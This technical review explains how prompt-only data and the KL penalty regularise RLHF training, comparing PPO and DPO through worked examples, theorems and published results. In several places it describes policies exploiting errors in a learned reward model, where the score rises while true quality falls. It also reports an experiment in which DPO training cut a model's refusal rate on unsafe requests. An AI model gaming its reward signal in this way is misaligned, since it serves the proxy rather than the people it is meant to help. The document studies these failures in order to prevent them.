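# Prompt-only data as a regulariser in reinforcement learning from human feedback

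## What prompt-only data is and how training uses it

Prompt-only data is a collection of prompts for training a language model, without responses or human judgements. A prompt may be a question, an instruction or the opening of a sentence. The model writes its own responses during training. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's open-source training library TRL, gives an example record that contains only the words "The sky is". A preference record for the same prompt also contains two completions, "blue" marked as chosen and "green" as rejected.

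Such prompts are widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that turn human judgements of a model's responses into a training signal. Prompts are much cheaper to collect than judgements. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, point to a public collection of a million prompts from real users, none with a preference label. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, hold that training on unlabelled prompts also adds regularisation, a restraint that stops a model from following its training signal too far. Testing this claim requires knowing which part of training supplies the restraint.

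### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard recipe into three stages. It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train this model to imitate good responses to a set of prompts.

The next stage collects preference data. The fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and human labellers mark which they prefer. A record then consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

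$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the labellers' choices. It can then score any response to any prompt, including kinds of response that no labeller saw, but those scores may be wrong.

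In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A response sampled from the current policy is called on-policy. The classic algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy.

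In practice, developers repeat the loop, updating the preference data and reward models each time. Some do without a reward model when a program can check the answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system trained this way to avoid noise in a learned reward, which "could dominate the gradient signal".

### The objective

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy does not simply maximise reward. The quantity to maximise is

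$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y) \,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts and $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the log ratio: the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's. The reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio inside it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from policy to reference, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the departure costs.

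The penalty is a reverse KL divergence because it averages over responses the policy generates. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Responses that the policy has stopped producing contribute very little to the average, so the policy can lose one of the reference model's behaviours while adding little to the penalty. Lambert reports that a KL penalty on generated samples remains the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026.

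The only data the objective needs is a prompt, for which the policy writes a response. The policy and the reference model each assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that response. Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities from the policy's and summing over the response gives an estimate of the divergence. Suppose the response has 100 tokens and the policy gives each of them 1.1 times the probability that the reference gives. The summed log ratio is then about 9.5, and multiplying it by $\beta = 0.02$ gives a deduction of about 0.19. The algorithm uses the reward model's score for the response minus this deduction.

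This calculation uses no human labels, which were used earlier to train $r_\phi$. The penalty does not require the reward model either, only a prompt, a policy and a reference policy.

Implementations commonly divide the KL penalty among the tokens of a response. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), for instance, every token receives its own share of the penalty, while only the last token receives the reward. PPO also compares the policy with its own "old policy", which is easy to confuse with the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, distinguishes the two: PPO updates its old policy at every iteration, whereas the reference stays frozen after supervised fine-tuning. The reference is therefore the only one of the two that can anchor the policy over a whole training run.

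Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so the policy does not collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Their own method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), pursues the same objective without a reward model and without sampling. The objective has a known solution, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Turned round, this expresses the reward of a response as $\beta$ times its log ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting that expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself. Written with the same log ratio $\rho_\theta$ as the KL penalty, the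 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Every term in the DPO loss belongs to a labelled pair, so a prompt without labelled responses contributes nothing. The loss still compares the policy with the reference policy, but only on the two stored responses, not on text the policy would now generate. Rafailov and colleagues note that in their summarisation experiment, PPO used additional unlabelled Reddit prompts and DPO did not.

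A variant, online DPO, does use prompt-only data. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, and another model picks the better one to form the pair that the loss requires. In this report, "DPO" alone means the original version, which uses stored pairs.

### InstructGPT's three sets of prompts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI system. InstructGPT is long out of date as a model but still a useful example, because its developers kept a separate set of prompts for each stage of training and published the size of each set. Some prompts came from hired labellers, and the rest came from customers trying an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's test interface.

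| Training stage | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | Total | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A model response to imitate |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the reward model was trained on many more comparisons than prompts. The PPO run had 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one response to one prompt. The policy therefore wrote about eight responses per prompt, at different points in training as it changed. Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, to curb over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

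Li and colleagues class InstructGPT among the systems that train on a new, preference-free set of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues give no figure for how many of the PPO prompts also appear in the reward model's training data, but they report a similar mix of uses in the two sets, such as writing, brainstorming and answering questions. A prompt can therefore be new, in that nobody labelled responses to it, without being out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind that the preference data rarely or never contains.

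InstructGPT's developers also used a different sort of unlabelled data, which has nothing to do with prompts. After PPO the model did worse than the original GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, among them the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and a test of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues responded by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, a variant they named PPO-ptx. It adds one term to the objective:

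$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

In this term $x$ is a finished document, and training raises the probability of the words it already contains. Prompt-only data contains no response to imitate, so the policy has to write one, and something else has to determine whether that response should become more or less likely. *Safe RLHF* separates the two kinds of data in its notation, with one loss on a set of prompts and another on a set of finished texts. Because the pretraining corpus was unavailable, it uses supervised fine-tuning data for the imitation term.

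PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all the benchmarks, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Ouyang and colleagues also tried to get the same effect by increasing the KL penalty. Using their smallest model (1.3 billion parameters), they measured the penalty against the original GPT-3 and raised $\beta$ as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The benchmark losses remained, and the reward fell sharply. At least in that system, a penalty computed on customers' prompts did not work as a substitute for text from the pretraining corpus.

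### Three things called drift

Researchers speak of a policy "drifting" in at least three senses, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

Sometimes the policy gives an out-of-distribution response to a familiar prompt. For example, a user asks for a summary, as many users in the preference data did, and the policy produces something unlike any summary that the labellers compared. Lambert's examples of optimisation gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language and too many special characters. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) traces the problem to the fixed preference data: as the policy changes, its responses fall outside what the reward model learned from, and the scores become unreliable. Most arguments for the KL penalty concern these out-of-distribution responses.

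Drift can also mean bad behaviour on out-of-distribution prompts. A policy trained on everyday English questions might handle those well but fail on a legal query in Portuguese. Adding unfamiliar prompts to the training set may not fix this, because the reward model may be no better prepared for them than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts outside the reward model's distribution often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team went back to prompts from the reward model's preference data. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar samples better.

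Training can also cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. InstructGPT's decline on DROP and SQuAD is an example. Responses to customers' prompts can look fine while this happens, because the reinforcement learning stage never sampled the tasks on which the model got worse. A penalty computed on customers' prompts affects those tasks only indirectly, through weights that all the tasks share.

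### Prompts, penalty and reward

Prompts can regularise a model only through a term in the training objective that is computed on the responses to them. The same prompts can be used with very different terms.

If training uses only the reward, each extra prompt is another place where it can push the policy towards the reward model's mistakes. Some recent recipes do this by setting the penalty to zero, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows for the GSPO algorithm. If training uses only the penalty, the best possible policy is the reference policy, so the penalty makes sense only alongside another loss that teaches the model something, such as DPO on labelled pairs. PPO usually applies the reward and the penalty to the same responses, so if a PPO-trained model does not drift, the result does not show which of the two prevented the drift.

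The source of the prompts also varies. Li and colleagues distinguish between new responses to prompts in the preference data and responses to other prompts, and both are common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reused the prompts from its preference comparisons without the responses. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the same developers, added 491,142 model-written prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and 474,300 that asked for help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of story writing, excluded the preference data's prompts from policy training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most work takes its prompts from either the reward model's training data or a general pool of expected user queries.

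Whether a prompt is "old" or "new" depends on the data used to train the particular reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes 75,815 prompts from a well-known preference dataset but ignores that dataset's responses and labels during reinforcement learning. It scores the policy's responses with a reward model that another group released. People have labelled responses to those prompts before, but the prompts count as old only if that reward model was trained on them.

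Crossing the two distinctions gives four ways to use prompt-only data with a penalty.

| | Penalty alone | Reward plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts, from the preference data | The policy writes fresh responses to prompts that already have labelled pairs. Only the KL penalty applies to the fresh responses; the labels enter through a separate loss on the stored pairs. | The policy writes fresh responses to the same prompts. Each receives a reward-model score, less the KL penalty. |
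| New prompts, from outside the preference data | The policy writes responses to prompts with no labelled pairs. Only the KL penalty applies to them; the labels enter through a separate loss on other prompts. | The policy writes responses to prompts with no labelled pairs. Each receives a reward-model score, less the KL penalty. |

DPO is not in this table because it does not train on fresh responses. An experiment that compares PPO on new prompts with DPO on stored pairs therefore changes the prompts, the source of the responses, and whether a reward model is used at the same time.

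## Why a penalty on unlabelled responses could stop drift

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they left open how well it would generalise out of distribution compared with training on an explicit reward model. A year later, Xu and colleagues offered an answer that favours PPO. Preference data covers only a few of the possible responses to any prompt, and PPO can exploit the reward model's errors on the rest. DPO has no reward model to exploit, but a policy can still minimise the DPO loss while favouring responses outside the data. According to Xu and colleagues, PPO differs because it "can leverage prompt-only data" to generate responses beyond the preference data, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy drifts on those responses.

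### The theorem and its counterexample

Xu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 compares two sets of policies. The PPO set contains every policy that results from training a reward model to the lowest possible loss on the preference data and then maximising that model's reward minus the KL penalty. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. The theorem states that the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot produce.

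The proof that PPO solutions minimise the DPO loss uses the correspondence between policies and rewards from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Any policy implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss for that reward. The DPO loss therefore cannot go below the lowest reward-model loss. If a reward model attains this lowest loss, the best policy for it under the KL penalty implies the same reward, up to a constant for each prompt that cancels in comparisons, so that policy also has the lowest possible DPO loss. So if PPO can exploit an error in such a reward model, DPO can arrive at the same bad policy.

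*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the KL-penalised optimum may fail to minimise the DPO loss. This result and that of Xu and colleagues can both hold, despite appearing to contradict each other, because the proof concerns the optimum for the true reward, whereas Xu and colleagues start from a reward model fitted to the same labels that DPO uses.

To show that the set of DPO solutions is larger, Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and a single label, which ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$. The reference policy gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the trained policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) is therefore a DPO solution, although it produces the unlabelled response $y_3$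 90% of the time. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the best policy under the penalty multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero. PPO's solution is (1, 0, 0).

Real language models do not assign a probability of exactly zero, because the reference model computes its probabilities with a softmax, a function whose outputs are always positive (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025, *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*). A more realistic version of the example uses a reference policy of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

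| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves probability to $y_1$ | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Drifts to $y_3$ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.27 |

For the drifting policy, the KL divergence is $0.10\ln(0.10/0.49)+0.90\ln(0.90/0.02)$, or $-0.16+3.43=3.27$ nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). The large term comes from $y_3$, which has no label. Both trained policies have the same DPO loss, but their penalties differ by about 2.6 nats.

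Among policies with zero DPO loss, the one with the smallest reverse KL is about (0.96, 0, 0.04), which is the reference policy with $y_2$ removed and the other probabilities rescaled. Even a very weak penalty would select it. So when many policies fit the labels equally well, a KL penalty can select one without a reward model or more labels.

### Why the penalty needs the policy's own responses

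Training does not use the value of the penalty directly but its gradient, the direction in which the penalty rises fastest as the model's weights change. For a single prompt, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

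The last sum is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always one, so this sum is zero. In the remaining sum, $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which turns it into an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

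Here $\rho_\theta$ is again the log ratio of policy to reference probability. Training moves against this gradient, so it lowers the probability of responses that have become much more likely than under the reference.

If each response has its own adjustable raw score, which the softmax turns into a probability, then the penalty's gradient for a score is the response's probability times the amount by which its log ratio exceeds the average. For the drifting policy, this is $+0.49$ for $y_3$, $-0.49$ for $y_1$ and zero for $y_2$, so a training step lowers the score of $y_3$ and raises that of $y_1$. Nine in ten sampled responses would be $y_3$, which makes the problem easy to detect. The stored pair contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and minimising the average log ratio on those two would lower the probability of both, which is the opposite of what the penalty should do.

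A similar mistake can occur in code. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes the common practice of estimating the KL divergence from samples and letting the software differentiate the estimate. This ignores that changing the policy also changes which responses it produces. With the plain log ratio as the estimate, the computed gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The note lists TRL and another open-source library, Open Instruct, among the projects that such errors might affect. Subtracting the penalty from the reward, as InstructGPT's developers did, avoids this error.

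The samples can be slightly out of date. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) explains how to use responses from an older version of the policy by weighting each one by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. Responses from the reference policy are better suited to the forward KL, which averages over what the reference would write. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the forward KL because its training data comes from the reference policy. In the three-response example, both trained policies give $y_2$ zero probability, although the reference produces it about half the time. The forward KL is therefore infinite for both and would not distinguish the good policy from the bad one.

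On-policy sampling can also miss rare responses. A response with probability 0.001 has about a 40% chance ($1-0.999^{512}$) of appearing at least once in 512 samples. When it doesn't appear, the estimated penalty has no term for it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

The penalty cannot directly affect a response that the policy never samples. This matters less in PPO, because such a response also earns no reward, so nothing reinforces it directly. The risk is greater when the penalty is combined with DPO on stored pairs, because updates on those pairs can raise the probability of a response that the policy has never sampled. The penalty cannot directly counteract that increase until the policy starts to sample the response.

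Dropping an old behaviour also adds little KL divergence. If the reference policy behaves in a certain way 1% of the time, a policy can stop doing so altogether with a divergence of only about 0.01 nats, provided it raises the probability of everything else proportionally.

### The part of the DPO loss that needs no labels

The counterexample shows that the labels can leave policies tied, but it does not identify which part of the DPO loss is responsible. Guo and colleagues find the cause by splitting the loss into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not.

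The idea is easiest to follow for one labelled pair. Let $\Delta$ be $\beta$ times the log ratio of the preferred response minus $\beta$ times that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which can be rewritten as

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Only the first term needs a label, because swapping the two responses reverses its sign but leaves the term in brackets unchanged. The term in brackets contributes least when $\Delta=0$, that is, when training has changed the probabilities of both responses by the same factor.

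Guo and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 extends this to all the pairs that could arise when someone draws two responses from a distribution $\mu$ and compares them. Write $r_\theta(y)$ for $\beta\rho_\theta(y)$ and $\mathcal{B}(q)$ for a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The full DPO loss then has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

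The score $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ wins a comparison with a random other response, minus one half. Human judgements enter only through this score. The rest of the objective is a regulariser, which grows as the log ratios of different responses move apart.

If $\mu$ gives every response some probability, the regulariser is zero only when all the log ratios are equal. Since probabilities sum to one, this happens only when the policy equals the reference. Ordinary DPO, however, estimates both parts on the labelled pairs. With one pair per prompt, the regulariser compares just two log ratios, so dividing the policy's probabilities for both responses by a hundred leaves it unchanged. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination.

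*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem as one equation with two unknowns. In its example, the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, $\beta$ is 1, and the target is for the preferred response to win ten times out of eleven. The loss is then lowest whenever the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. (The paper prints 0.001 instead of 0.004, which would make the ratio five.) Both responses gain probability in the first solution and lose most of it in the second.

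Adding unlabelled responses to the regulariser removes this freedom. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.1$, the regulariser's divergence on the unlabelled pair $y_1$ and $y_3$ is about 0.0006 for the policy that moved to $y_1$ and about sixty times as large, 0.036, for the one that drifted. Guo and colleagues prove that with the regulariser restored in full, any optimal policy multiplies the probability of every unlabelled response by the same factor. Responses that win more than half their comparisons have their probability multiplied by a larger factor, and those that lose more than half by a smaller one.

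This is a more precise version of Xu and colleagues' point, since DPO's loss contains a regulariser that ought to cover unlabelled responses. That regulariser averages over a fixed distribution, whereas PPO's penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses. As the policy's probability of giving a response approaches zero, DPO's regulariser grows to infinity, while that response's term in the reverse KL shrinks to zero.

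Guo and colleagues also warn that sampling extra responses may not be enough, because a finite sample still leaves all other responses unconstrained. Their algorithm avoids sampling by treating all unlabelled responses as a single group. The warning applies most clearly to a sample drawn once and reused. PPO draws new responses throughout training, so if probability moves to a new response, that response will start to appear in the samples.

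### When both probabilities fall

Underdetermination matters because training does not always reach a sensible solution. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a typical case in which the probability of the rejected response falls throughout, while that of the preferred response rises slowly at first and then falls.

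Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and reproduce it by training models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and allowed a one-token answer. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

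Researchers disagree about the cause. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, point to an imbalance in the gradients. As the rejected response becomes rare, the gradient with respect to its probability grows very large while the one for the preferred response shrinks, so training mainly suppresses the rejected response. The preferred response then becomes less likely too, because the two share many tokens. But this imbalance depends on measuring the gradient in probabilities. Guo and colleagues write it in log probabilities, where it pushes the two responses in opposite directions with equal weight, and that weight shrinks as the gap between them widens. The shared tokens therefore explain much of the preferred response's decline.

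Razin and colleagues' analysis supports this. They find that the preferred response tends to lose more probability when the model has similar internal representations of the two responses. They prevented the drop in refusals without prompt-only data by removing the most similar pairs from the training set, and this worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

*MaPPO* (2025) summarises another explanation for the decline, from later work by Rafailov and others. Any change to a model lowers, on average, the log probability of responses drawn from the old model. If the reference policy was fine-tuned to imitate the preferred responses, their probability will inevitably fall somewhat. This cannot be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues also observed the decline in models without such fine-tuning.

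Whatever the cause, the lost probability must move to other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) concludes that it shifts towards out-of-distribution responses and reports measuring such a shift. But responses outside the labelled pair are not always out-of-distribution, as the lower-case "yes" illustrates. *MaPPO* also describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of most responses and concentrates it on the one that the model already favoured. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show theoretically that in a simple model that ignores word order, the probability moves to sequences that only repeat the token most over-represented in the preferred response.

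The KL penalty discourages some of these changes more than others. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and training takes 0.4 away from the second. Moving it to the first response, which was already common, produces a reverse KL of 0.37 nats, while moving it to the third produces 2.24. The penalty therefore discourages drift towards text the reference would hardly ever write much more than it discourages squeezing. It also doesn't depend on what a response means, so training can amplify an unwanted answer that the reference already gives fairly often and incur only a small penalty.

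### Where the counterexample stops

The claim that PPO excludes some DPO solutions depends on the zero probability in Xu and colleagues' reference policy, but the problem with DPO can occur without it. Fisch and colleagues prove that even when the reference policy gives every response some probability, the policies that minimise the DPO loss can include ones that almost never produce any preferred response. Their result assumes that no response appears as both preferred and rejected, and that each response has its own parameter. Changing $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but does not rule it out.

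Without the zero, PPO is no longer immune to drift. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that when a reward model attaining the lowest loss exists, DPO and penalised reward maximisation have the same optimal policy, and that every policy, including the drifting policy (0.10, 0, 0.90), is optimal for some reward. With $\beta=0.1$, PPO would produce those odds between $y_3$ and $y_1$ if the reward model scored $y_3$ just 0.54 points above $y_1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that lead means people would be predicted to prefer $y_3$ about 63% of the time. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a lead of 0.11 would be enough. The single label in the example doesn't constrain the score of $y_3$, so the outcome depends on how the reward model generalises. The size of the error needed to cause drift is proportional to $\beta$, the strength of the penalty.

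The theorem also assumes that training reaches an exact optimum. With one label that always favours $y_1$, no finite reward reaches that optimum, because widening the gap between the scores always lowers the loss further. Fisch and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model provides some regularisation because its scores are finite, so it never implies that one response is certain to beat another. This regularisation comes from the reward model, not from the KL penalty.

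Less one-sided labels also remove part of the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that if every compared response has some chance of winning, minimising the DPO loss does not drive any response's probability to zero unless it was already zero under the reference policy. The loss can still leave the overall level of the two responses' probabilities undetermined, as in Asadi and colleagues' example. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO solution is unique when both the sampled pairs and the reference policy cover every response.

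Training will also not necessarily reach every policy that minimises the loss. Yan and colleagues criticise Xu and colleagues for analysing only the end point of optimisation, and the three-response example supports this criticism. Training starts from the reference policy of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), again with a separate raw score for each response. Each DPO step raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. Once the first two scores have moved by two points each, the policy is about (0.977, 0.018, 0.005), so the unlabelled response, $y_3$, has become less likely. DPO would never reach (0.10, 0, 0.90) this way. In a similarly idealised analysis, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that a DPO step leaves the probability of a response outside the data unchanged. The drift that Razin and colleagues observed depends on responses sharing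 parameters, which the counterexample does not model.

Shared parameters and limited models can also change whether DPO or training with a reward model does better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs cases of both, depending on which policies and rewards the models can represent.

The counterexample's most important limitation for prompt-only data is that it has no prompts. It concerns three responses in one unchanging situation, so it supports penalising unlabelled responses but does not show whether new prompts help. Xu and colleagues' eight-by-eight simulation does not show this either, because every prompt in it has some labelled pairs.

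The reasoning partly extends to new prompts. A prompt with no labelled pair contributes nothing to the DPO loss, so the loss does not depend on how the policy responds to it. A KL penalty on sampled responses would favour the reference policy's behaviour there. This would affect the labelled prompts only through shared weights, and PPO would also apply its reward, including any errors, to the new prompts. Fresh responses to the old prompts would be enough to produce the effect in the counterexample.

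## What the theorems guarantee

The three-response counterexample shows that DPO can drift to a response that PPO would never produce, but not how much quality either method loses when its reward is slightly wrong. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove bounds on that loss in *The Importance of Online Data*. They compare the trained policy with the best policy on the true objective, which is the reward people would really give minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the reference policy. The bounds depend on coverage, meaning how much probability the reference policy puts on the responses that another policy would produce.

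### Global and local coverage

Global coverage means that there is a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

"Every policy" includes policies that always give the same response, so the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A language model meets this condition only if $C_{\text{glo}}$ is extremely large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most one, so some sequence has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$.

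Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies whose reverse KL from the reference, averaged over prompts, is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. Its constant, $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$, is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be much smaller. Song and colleagues assume that the labelled responses came from the reference policy, so a response that the reference covers poorly is also rare in the preference data.

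### Why DPO needs global coverage

Song and colleagues assume that the reward implied by a DPO policy is accurate on the reference policy's responses, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. This assumption favours DPO, because preference labels reveal only differences between rewards, not their absolute level. Xu and colleagues' counterexample allows errors of any size.

DPO can fail even under the generous assumption. Proposition 4.1 states that if the reference policy lacks global coverage, some policy meets the accuracy condition but has a true objective of minus infinity.

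The proof again uses three responses, with a reference policy that never produces $y_3$. The best policy divides all its probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose another policy's implied reward is too low by a small amount $e$ on both. Its probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the best policy's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(-e/\beta)$, and the rest goes to $y_3$. With $\beta=0.05$, an error of only 0.05 leaves 63% for $y_3$. The reverse KL is then infinite, because the reference gives $y_3$ no probability.

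The infinite loss depends on that zero probability, which a softmax never produces. Song and colleagues prove that when the reference policy has global coverage, the loss from DPO is at most of the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This guarantee applies to language models, but it multiplies the reward error by $10^{470}$ or more. The theorem therefore offers no useful assurance that DPO runs will go well, though it doesn't imply that they usually go wrong.

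Coverage is easier when responses share features. In another of the paper's examples, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the three responses have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Labels on $y_1$ and $y_2$ are enough to work out the reward of $y_3$, because if $y_2$ is better than $y_1$ by 4.5 points, $y_3$ must be better than $y_1$ by 9. DPO correctly raises the probability of the unlabelled $y_3$ and lowers that of both labelled responses. (The paper prints the feature weights as 10 and 1, which would make $y_3$ the worst response; the example works with the weights swapped.) So a fall in both labelled probabilities can indicate good generalisation as well as drift.

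### What the penalty guarantees

For online training such as PPO, Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. Their Lemma 4.1 then limits how far the policy can move:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The reference policy has zero penalty and an average score of at least $-R'$, so the policy that maximises reward minus penalty must also achieve at least $-R'$ on that objective. Its average score is at most $R'$, so its penalty is at most $2R'$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the bound.

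With rewards bounded by 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the bound is 40 nats. A policy reaches that on a 100-token response if it makes each token about 1.5 times as probable as the reference does. In the version of the three-response example where the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.02, no policy can move more than 3.9 nats from the reference, so a limit of 40 would not exclude any policy, including the drifting one, which moves 3.27.

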